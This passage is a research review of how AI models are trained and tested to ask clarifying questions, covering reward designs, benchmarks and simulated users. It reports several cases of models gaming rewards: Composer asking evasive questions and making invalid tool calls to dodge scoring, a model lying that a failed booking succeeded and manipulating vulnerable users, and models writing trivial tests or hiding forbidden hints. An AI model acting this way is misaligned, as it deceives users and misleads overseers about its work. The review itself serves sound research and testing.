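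Composer also learned to avoid being scored by making invalid tool calls, which are malformed commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor used to discard training examples that contained these calls, so Composer made them on tasks it would probably fail, and those failures never counted. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples. In both cases, Composer learned to give the unscored reply on hard tasks. Evasive questions should therefore cluster on tasks the model does badly, whether or not the request is ambiguous, and the user's answers should make little difference to what the model does next.

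Jackson and colleagues do not disclose the reward formula, the quirk that caused the problem, how often Composer asked questions, or how they changed the reward. They chart the editing rate but give no rate for useful questions, so outsiders can't tell whether Composer still asked them after the fix. Their published comparison for Composer 1.5 doesn't answer this either. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but if the first figure counts only edits the model made, the model could improve it by avoiding risky edits.

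They argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, because cheating that passes on a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users who want work done. In this case, catching it still required someone to monitor the editing rate.

### A bonus for every turn

Composer's questions escaped a penalty. A direct bonus for interaction can do more damage. *FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) found this with a model that answers questions about long videos. The model had no user to ask, and each extra turn fetched more frames or looked up a frame number.

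In one experiment, the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0.2 for every turn before answering, up to 0.6, even if the answer was wrong. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then collapsed at around step 270 of training. By then, the model's written reasoning only repeated its next command, and its final answer was random.

He and colleagues then gave the bonus only when the final answer was right. Training still collapsed, this time at around step 170. Under the same bonus, an assistant that asked three pointless questions before returning a correct customer list would earn 1.6, compared with 1 for returning it immediately. The model can no longer earn the bonus with a wrong answer, but it can still earn it by adding useless turns before a right one.

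An unconditional bonus for using a particular command at least once also failed, because the model looked up the same timestamp again and again. Giving the bonus only after a right answer prevented this, although some commands still contradicted the model's own reasoning. Accuracy improved after the researchers added an automatic check that gave zero reward to any attempt with repeated or inconsistent commands.

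An assistant could also learn to ask too few questions. When He and colleagues rewarded correct formatting, the model soon stopped fetching frames, because a random guess in the right format reliably earned some reward. An assistant that risks a formatting penalty whenever it asks could stop asking for the same reason.

### Over-asking in models trained to clarify

CollabLLM's needless questions on clear requests are one measured case of over-asking. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, measured another kind, in which the model asks the user to do its work. They trained a 36-billion-parameter model on coding and web-research tasks with vague requests. A simulated user sorted each question by the effort of answering it:

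- Low effort means that the answer was in the full request, which the model hadn't seen.
- Medium effort means that the user had to think and then couldn't answer.
- High effort means that the user had to do extra work, such as reading the code.

The reward subtracted 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one, and added 0.05 if every question was low-effort. Without this part of the reward, the model asked more medium- and high-effort questions as training went on. On the coding task, the user's effort stayed low in only 38% of sessions, compared with 76% under the full reward. The task score was also slightly lower, at 53.4 compared with 56.3.

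Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the trained model on real coding problems. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79%. Some complained that it asked excessive or generic questions, or repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. Despite the large penalty, the trained model asked more high-effort questions than the models it was compared with. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between the simulator's estimates of effort and real people's.

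Some replies look like questions but give the user nothing to answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes two common failures of this kind: the model answers its own question in the same message, or it restates the request as a statement. In the paper's experiment, a bonus tied to the decision whether to ask roughly halved the failure rate, so such a bonus isn't always harmful. But a reward that only detects whether a reply looks like a question would also reward these failures.

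### Safeguards and their side effects

In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for asking questions while training a model to correct health misinformation. At each turn, the model could ask about the user's concern or give its correction. The penalty rose with the number of questions already asked, and a language model scored the corrections from 0 to 1.

| Base price | Average turns | Quality of the correction |
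|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 |

The quality score doesn't include the penalty for asking, so unpenalised questions apparently made the corrections themselves worse. A very small penalty was enough to prevent this, and raising it fivefold changed little. The users were simulated, and a penalty that works for them may be too small for real people.

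A penalty that rises with each question can also act as a hidden limit on the number of questions. Suppose the first question about the customer list carries a penalty of 0.1, the second 0.2 and the third 0.3. Settling the last open point justifies a penalty of at most 0.27, so the model never asks a third question, even when three points were open and the third matters as much as the first.

Training with impatient simulated users works much like a penalty on questions, and it can make a model ask too few. Pranav M R and colleagues tested their trained models under two conditions. In one, the models had to ask as many questions as there were missing details, and in the other, they could stop whenever they chose. In tests with patient users, the model trained with patient users got 1.86 fewer answers when it could stop freely than when the number of questions was fixed, and the model trained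 with impatient users got 4.78 fewer. Both stopped before they had recovered all the missing information.

Questions also differ in how much effort they require from the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds extra penalties for questions that are hard to read or unlikely to help. Those penalties depend on a language model's judgement, which the trained model could learn to exploit, for example by making a trivial question sound important.

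A rule that rewards a question only if the final result improves has to count losses as well as gains. Suppose every user means matching rows, so the question is needless. In about 8% of cases, asking still leads by luck to a correct list where a direct answer would have failed. In 17%, asking fails where a direct answer would have succeeded, mostly because users leave. A bonus for improvements alone would reward the 8% and ignore the 17%.

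Multiplying the success score by a discount for each question has a different weakness. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) uses such a score to evaluate agents that navigate to a particular object. Failed attempts score zero however many questions the agent asked. That is reasonable for evaluation, but as a training reward it would give the model no reason to avoid questions on tasks it expects to fail, which is where Composer's evasive questions appeared. Subtracting a penalty for each question instead lowers the reward even when the attempt fails.

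**Clear requests in the training mix.** In Sun and colleagues' data, one request in thirteen was precise. After training, their model asked about nearly every vague coding request, up from half, and still seldom asked about precise ones. So a small share of clear requests can be enough, though learning starts slowly. In the running example, asking gains 0.17 on the ambiguous request and loses 0.19 on a clear one. If more than 53% of requests are ambiguous, a model that can't yet tell the two kinds apart therefore does best by always asking.

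Another risk is that the model learns to recognise how the developer made the data. If a language model produced every vague request by removing details from a clear one, the model in training may respond to the style of those edits rather than to the missing details. A better dataset would include short requests that are clear and long ones that leave out something important.

Zhao and colleagues allowed three turns in their tests and required an answer on the last. A limit like this prevents endless evasion but adds no penalty for questions within it. A model can still put off a task by using up the whole allowance before answering. It can also pack several questions into one message, so the developer should count questions rather than turns.

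*IntentRL* penalises redundant and off-topic questions, starting with the first repetition. It does so only in the training stage where the model explores freely, because the expert conversations used in the other stage contain no such errors. Repetition is easy to detect when the wording is the same. A stricter detector may penalise a model for asking again after an unclear answer, even when asking again is right. With a looser one, the model learns to rephrase repeated questions to avoid the penalty.

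*LHAW* (2026) distinguishes three patterns that are useful to monitor: repeated questions, questions about information already in the request, and sets of three or more questions that bring little improvement. Repeated questions suggest that training lacks a repetition penalty, questions about information already given suggest that it includes too few clear requests, and large sets with little benefit suggest that the penalty for each question is too low.

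No single safeguard prevents all these failures. Most can be addressed by applying a penalty for each question and properly scoring conversations that end without a result. Both measures follow directly from the rule for when a question deserves reward. The other safeguards mainly compensate for errors in the penalty or gaps in the data.

### Rewards for changing the user

Rewarding later turns has a more fundamental problem, even when the penalty for asking a question is set correctly: the reward depends on what the user does in those turns, which the model can influence. If each turn adds to the reward, such as through a satisfaction rating, the model gains by prolonging the conversation. If the reward depends on whether users get what they end up asking for, the model gains by steering them towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

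Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time at removing rows that match exactly but only 60% of the time at producing one row per customer. A neutral question offers both options. If the model instead asks the leading question "Shall I just remove the rows that match exactly?", half of the users who wanted one row per customer accept the easier job.

| Question | Scored by what users finally ask for | Scored by what they wanted at the start |
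|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leading | 0.66 | 0.49 |

The first score would train the model to ask the leading question, although it serves users worse.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to keep asking for more information as if nothing had happened. Those requests for information were evasive questions much like Composer's.

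Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data partly backfired. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. In a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the change.

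These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so manipulation doesn't require a long reward horizon. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect the problem to grow as methods improve. Multi-turn training has since become more practical, as CollabLLM and later methods show. Cursor now trains on live users, whereas Williams and colleagues had to simulate theirs.

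Scoring against a goal fixed before the conversation removes much of the incentive to steer the user. Many simulated users already have such a goal, and in the table, scoring against it makes the neutral question the better choice. Real users seldom record their goals beforehand, and scoring against a fixed goal would also penalise good questions that rightly change their minds.

### Optimising one step at a time

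Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a more general defence. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, stops later rewards from influencing earlier actions. At each step *i*, training looks for the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i, a_i) + r^{A}(s_i, a_i)$$

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards the model actually receives later. Under MONA, the leading question earns nothing from the easier job that follows. It earns only what the overseer thinks of it when the model asks it.

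In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write. With MONA and the same rewards for each step, its code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The correct decisions depended on nationality, which the model was not supposed to use. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, but training with MONA did not.

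When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the result of a frozen model finishing the task, instead of on a judgement about the summary, the hidden hints came back. This result matters most for clarifying questions because CollabLLM's simulated continuations and Zhang, Knox and Choi's outcome labels similarly score a question by what happens after it. Farquhar and colleagues rank simulated outcomes in which the AI itself continues as the second least safe of six sources of approval. They often prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing what the model does next.

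They make the same argument against Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation, which they say helps with a single misleading reply but lets the model benefit from plans that span several replies. They would rather keep foresight and deal with misleading replies in other ways.

Under MONA, the model can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value, and it can still learn to make a single reply look better than it is. Composer's evasion was an example of the second problem, since each question scored higher than a risky edit within a single step. MONA would prevent it only if the overseer gave accurate scores. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would improve monitoring first.

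### Judging a question before the reply

An overseer can judge a question without seeing the user's reply, and seeing it can even mislead them, because the question's value is an average over all the replies users might give.

The overseer needs accurate figures. An overseer who is wrongly sure of what users mean will reject a useful question, just as a labeler might. Overseers also need to know how well the model does the job, or they will approve endless sensible-sounding questions about the very messy list.

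A developer can supply these figures from earlier conversations, which seems compatible with MONA because the question being judged can't change existing data. But if the developer keeps updating the figures from the trained model's own conversations, steering can gradually return. After a month of leading questions, the recorded split would be 80/20 instead of 60/40, and the overseer would start to approve of guessing.

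When Song and colleagues used a short horizon without such an overseer, rewarding only the gain visible in the user's next response, the quality of the corrections fell from 0.72 to 0.60. An overseer's estimate would have to make up that loss, but Farquhar and colleagues' experiments didn't include clarifying questions.

For requests like the customer list, where a developer can fix the goal in advance, rewards based on later results are the better choice at present. The case for an overseer is stronger where the conversation itself can shape what the user wants, as with advice or matters of taste. A developer could test the use of an overseer with little effort by having people score questions before any reply and comparing their scores with average results over many simulated users whose goals are fixed. If the two agree closely, the developer could do without the later results, at least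 for requests with fixed goals.

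## Testing whether the model asks well

After training, a developer must test whether the model asks about the right requests, asks the right question and uses the reply. The two obvious measures, how often the model asks and how often its final answer is right, can each hide a serious fault.

Suppose a test contains 25 ambiguous requests, like the one to remove duplicates, and 75 clear ones, and the simulated user always replies. One model asks about all 100 requests, a second asks only about the 25 ambiguous ones, and a third asks about 25 chosen at random. The first two get 90% right, so accuracy doesn't reflect the first model's 75 needless questions. The third asks as often as the second but gets only 83% right.

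How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. On under-specified office tasks from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany, *LHAW* reports that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Gulati and colleagues gave the same three models a selection of those tasks and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. The selection may explain part of the difference, but instructions matter too. In another *LHAW* experiment, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when its prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive.

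### RegretBench

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark that scores the whole conversation. Each item has an ambiguous request, a hidden list of possible meanings, and the details that tell them apart. For example, "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" is ambiguous because several forts share the name, and the country tells them apart. The model sees only the request and can ask any question in its own words.

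A program then matches each question to the detail it addresses. For example, it matches "Which country do you mean?" to the country, and a language model playing the user replies according to the meaning drawn for that conversation. A question about how soon the user needs the answer would match no detail, so the model being tested would learn nothing and lose points.

The score of a conversation τ with hidden meaning *z* is

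$$R(\tau, z) = U(\hat{z}, z) - \lambda \sum_t N_t - \sum_t p_t$$

where *U* is 1 if the model's final answer fits the user's meaning and 0 otherwise, *N*<sub>t</sub> is the number of tokens the model writes at turn *t*, λ is a fixed price per token, and *p*<sub>t</sub> is a penalty. Penalties apply to questions that match no detail, to further questions once the meaning is clear, and to a model that has not answered by the turn limit. They also apply when the user is unsure, refuses, goes off topic or contradicts an earlier reply, so a model can lose points for a good question that the user handles badly.

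An average score is hard to interpret because some requests gain more from clarification than others. Ta and colleagues therefore compare each model with a reference planner, a program that chooses among the same details under the same costs. A model's regret is the planner's average score minus its own. Normalised regret divides this by how much the planner gains over the best immediate answer:

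$$\text{Normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{model}}}{\max(R_{\text{planner}} - R_{\text{immediate}},\ \varepsilon)}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With the running example's values, a planner that asks once scores 0.71 and an immediate answer scores 0.54, a difference of 0.17. A model that always answers directly therefore has a normalised regret of 1. A model that asks four questions where one would do scores 0.41, even if no additional users leave, so its normalised regret is about 1.8. It gets more lists right than the model that always answers directly, but serves users worse overall.

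The table gives the results on factual questions, with cooperative users and at most five turns of questions.

| Model | Correct meaning | Turns of questions | Token cost | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 84% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75% | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 73% | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
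| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 80% | 1.15 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% | 1.39 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, reasoning | 71% | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 1.63 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| GPT 5 Mini, reasoning | 77% | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 1.63 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano, reasoning | 72% | 1.45 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
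| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 64% | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning | 71% | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2Think V2, reasoning | 74% | 4.08 | 4.58 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning as often as GPT 4.1 but used almost twice as many turns, which cancelled nearly all the benefit of asking. K2Think V2 is the extreme case, with a negative score that comes mostly from the length of its output. If the token total includes hidden reasoning, users never had to read much of that output. Even without the token penalty, its other penalties would leave it at about 0.27, compared with 0.77 for GPT 4.1. The published parts of the score don't add up exactly for K2Think V2, K2-V2 or the reasoning version of Grok, so small differences involving those models mean little.

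Two other user personas are harder to deal with. The vague user gives partial or hesitant replies, and the contradictory user sometimes gives conflicting information. Qwen 3.5 Flash with reasoning and Llama 4 Maverick both score 0.57 with cooperative users, but with contradictory users Qwen falls to 0.40 and Maverick to 0.49, a difference that a test with only cooperative users would miss.

On product searches, none of the three models tested clearly beat an immediate recommendation. Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 1.07 and Grok 2.01.

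Several design choices limit what these scores mean. RegretBench gives every meaning of a request equal probability, which Zhang and Choi found tends to exaggerate the value of asking. Ta and colleagues also kept only requests whose wording signals the ambiguity, where no meaning dominates and where clarification changes the answer. They dropped "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone means the same person. A model that always asks for clarification could therefore score well.

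Regret is also measured against a planner that no chat model can match. Adding a model's regret to its score gives the planner's score, which is above 0.99 for nearly every model. So the planner almost always finds the right meaning with almost nothing deducted from its score, while a real assistant has to write sentences. A model that got every meaning right with GPT 4.1's token cost and no penalties would still have a normalised regret of roughly 0.2. Finally, the token cost counts only what the assistant writes, not the user's effort in replying.

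### Medical questions

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, tests, among other things, whether a model seeks missing context. Physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for it, according to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026), which builds a separate benchmark of follow-up questions from the same conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a conversation's criteria give 8 points for asking whether the user is pregnant and 4 for clear advice about a medicine. A response that gives clear advice without asking would score 33%.

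HealthBench's criteria apply to a single reply, so they can show whether a model asks when physicians think it should, but not what the model does with the answer.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) described context-seeking on HealthBench as still unreliable. The newest evidence is more favourable but comes from the model's developer. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than either older models or physicians who wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI's written account gives no rate for these failures.

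Tests that continue the consultation are less encouraging. Missing patient information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10–15 percentage points in *MedClarify* (2026), so good questions could reduce errors substantially. But *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) recounts that telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse on MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which the model can request more information. One possible reason is that models tend to respond superficially to unclear answers and often fail to follow up, as they did in *AIPatient Arena* (2026).

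### Agents with under-specified tasks

*LHAW* starts from tasks that agents can complete, removes information, and runs the agents again to see whether the loss matters. It has 100 coding variants adapted from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Without the missing information, agents always failed on 31 variants, got varying results on 34, and reliably inferred what was missing on 35. The table shows how many variants each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

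| Model | Runs with a question | Solved, no user available | Solved, user available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 gained 22 points from asking, which brought it to about its score on the complete tasks. It also asked too often. Even if it asked in every run where the missing information could matter, it must also have asked in almost half of the runs where agents could infer that information. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and gained nothing on the same measure. On the test's separate measure of partial progress, Gemini 3 Flash improved by seven points without asking any questions, so changes of that size on that measure are probably noise.

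The more recent *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether an agent finishes a task and whether it respects the task's restrictions. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six under-specified versions. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, with each of four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. Agents that asked a question received no reply. To estimate how much a reply would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each of those runs with the same system's average result on the complete task.

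| What the request leaves out | Finished | Respected the restrictions | Both | Both, if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the restrictions were missing, agents finished just as often but broke the rules nearly every time. With the customer list, an agent could similarly delete rows that the accounts department has to keep, and a test that checks only for duplicates would still pass. It's debatable whether an agent should ask about a rule nobody has mentioned, but it probably should before an irreversible deletion. The figures in the last column are optimistic because they assume that one question recovers everything the request left out.

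How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. On the under-specified versions, agents asked in an average of 8.5–10.7% of runs on three harnesses and 26.6% on the fourth. A developer should therefore test the whole product, since a model that asks well in one harness may not ask in another.

Some coding benchmarks also measure needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026) uses ClarifyCodeBench, which has 419 under-specified tasks and 80 complete ones. Its precision score is the share of all questions that uncover a missing requirement, so every question on a complete task lowers it. *ClarEval* (2026) instead instructs the agent to ask whenever a task is ambiguous. This fairly tests whether an agent can ask well, but not whether it would ask without being told.

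### Simulated users and real people

Most of these tests rely on simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such users differ from people. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks about flights and shopping. On an index of similarity to people that runs from 0 to 100, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

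The simulators cooperated too readily, supplied information too early and seldom seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to adapt without complaint. As a result, the assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated the assistant overall by 18% of the scale.

Other studies found similar differences. *TRACER* (2026) reports that real customer-service users are terse and reveal information bit by bit, while simulators based on Gemini and Doubao models often gave too much at once. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and were polite about twice as often. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) found that simulated meetings lacked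 much of the inconsistency and poor cooperation of real ones.

The biggest problem in testing clarifying questions is a simulated user that volunteers too much information. If the model asks which duplicates to remove and the simulated user also explains which row to keep, the model never has to ask the second question. A vague question can then look as good as a precise one. The test will overstate the value of the first question and won't show whether the model can follow up.

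A stronger or more specialised simulator doesn't necessarily fix this. General capability didn't reliably predict similarity to people, except among OpenAI's models, and the four simulators built to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. This seems to conflict with Suh and colleagues' better results from a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. However, the tasks differed, and resembling people on average may not be what makes a simulator useful for training.

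There is much less evidence on how often users leave. Zhou and colleagues compared communication style, information flow, requests for clarification and reactions to errors, but not how often users gave up. Their participants were also paid to play a customer, so they had less reason to leave than a real customer would. CollabLLM's user study doesn't settle this either. A developer has to use the product itself to measure what share of users reply.

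### What people do when an assistant asks

This issue arose with search engines before chat assistants. Zheng and colleagues cite research on search in which good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore further and improved their results, while poor ones hindered them.

The paper's own experiment shows why satisfaction is a risky measure. People who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and wrote fewer follow-up requests, but they also accepted more wrong recommendations. In a product's logs, higher satisfaction and fewer corrections would look like better answers, even if people had only stopped checking.

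Researchers can use logs from deployed assistants to see when models ask for clarification in real work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

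When Claude stopped, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Other reasons included requesting credentials (12%) and requesting approval (11%). A developer who counted every stop as a clarifying question would greatly overstate how often the model asks what the user means.

The reasons users interrupt Claude may be just as useful. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude probably should have asked a question in some of these cases, so a developer could collect them as possible examples of missed questions.

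Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself also classified the sessions. The published rates don't measure whether users answered or whether the answers improved the code. Logs are more informative when they link each question to what happened next. Cursor similarly caught Composer's evasive questions by tracking how often it edited code.

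### A test procedure

The following procedure applies to a chat assistant or an agent. The thresholds are based on the running example's figures, which a developer should replace with measured ones.

1. Build matched requests. Take a few hundred under-specified requests from real use and write a clear version of each that supplies the missing detail. Ask several people how they read the original, and give each reading the weight they gave it. Then run both versions with asking disabled. If the model does about as well on the original as on the clear version, the missing detail doesn't matter and the pair can't test for missed questions. If most pairs turn out this way, the test set has failed, and the developer needs a new one before judging the model.

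2. Measure missed and needless questions separately. Let *m* be the share of under-specified requests on which the model fails to ask, *n* the share of clear requests on which it asks, and *s* the share of real requests that are under-specified. The average loss per request is

$$L = 0.17\,s\,m + 0.19\,(1-s)\,n$$

   because a missed question loses 0.17 and a needless one 0.19. The model fails if it does worse than never asking or always asking. With *s* at 25%, never asking loses 0.043 and always asking loses 0.143. On CollabLLM's short-story test, the trained model would lose about 0.060 and the Llama model it started from about 0.049, so both would fail. If the assistant hedges or states an assumption instead of asking, score that reply by its result.

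3. Check that the model uses the reply. Save the conversation after the question and continue it once with each possible answer. The customer list should come out differently for "matching rows" and "one row per customer". The model fails if its results are clearly worse than on the clear version of the same request, where it had the same information from the start.

4. Add difficult users. One doesn't know the answer, one refuses and says to get on with it, one replies vaguely, and one contradicts an earlier message. The first two call for a stated assumption or both versions of the list. The model fails if it repeats the question to them, ends without a result, or succeeds less often than the 54% it would have reached by guessing. The question itself needs a separate mark. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) counts a request for information as adequate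 even when the patient can't answer, and records separately whether the information arrived.

5. Divide the gain by the user's effort. Run the under-specified requests with and without permission to ask, and divide the improvement by the number of questions or by the minutes users spend on them. One question about the customer list raises success from 54% to 81%, a gain of 0.27 for a cost of 0.1. The model fails if the gain per question is smaller than the cost. Check the last question separately as well. If a first question adds 0.27 and a second adds 0.03, the average of 0.15 looks acceptable although the second question wasn't worth asking.

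6. Run a trial with real users. Assign people at random to the new model or the old one, let them bring their own tasks, and let them leave whenever they like. Have someone else check the results against what each person wrote down beforehand. If every request were like the customer list, about 45 conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If only a quarter were, it would take about 450. The new model fails if under-specified requests don't turn out better, if clear ones turn out worse, or if people accept more wrong results. It also fails if fewer than 71% of users answer its questions, the break-even share in the running example.
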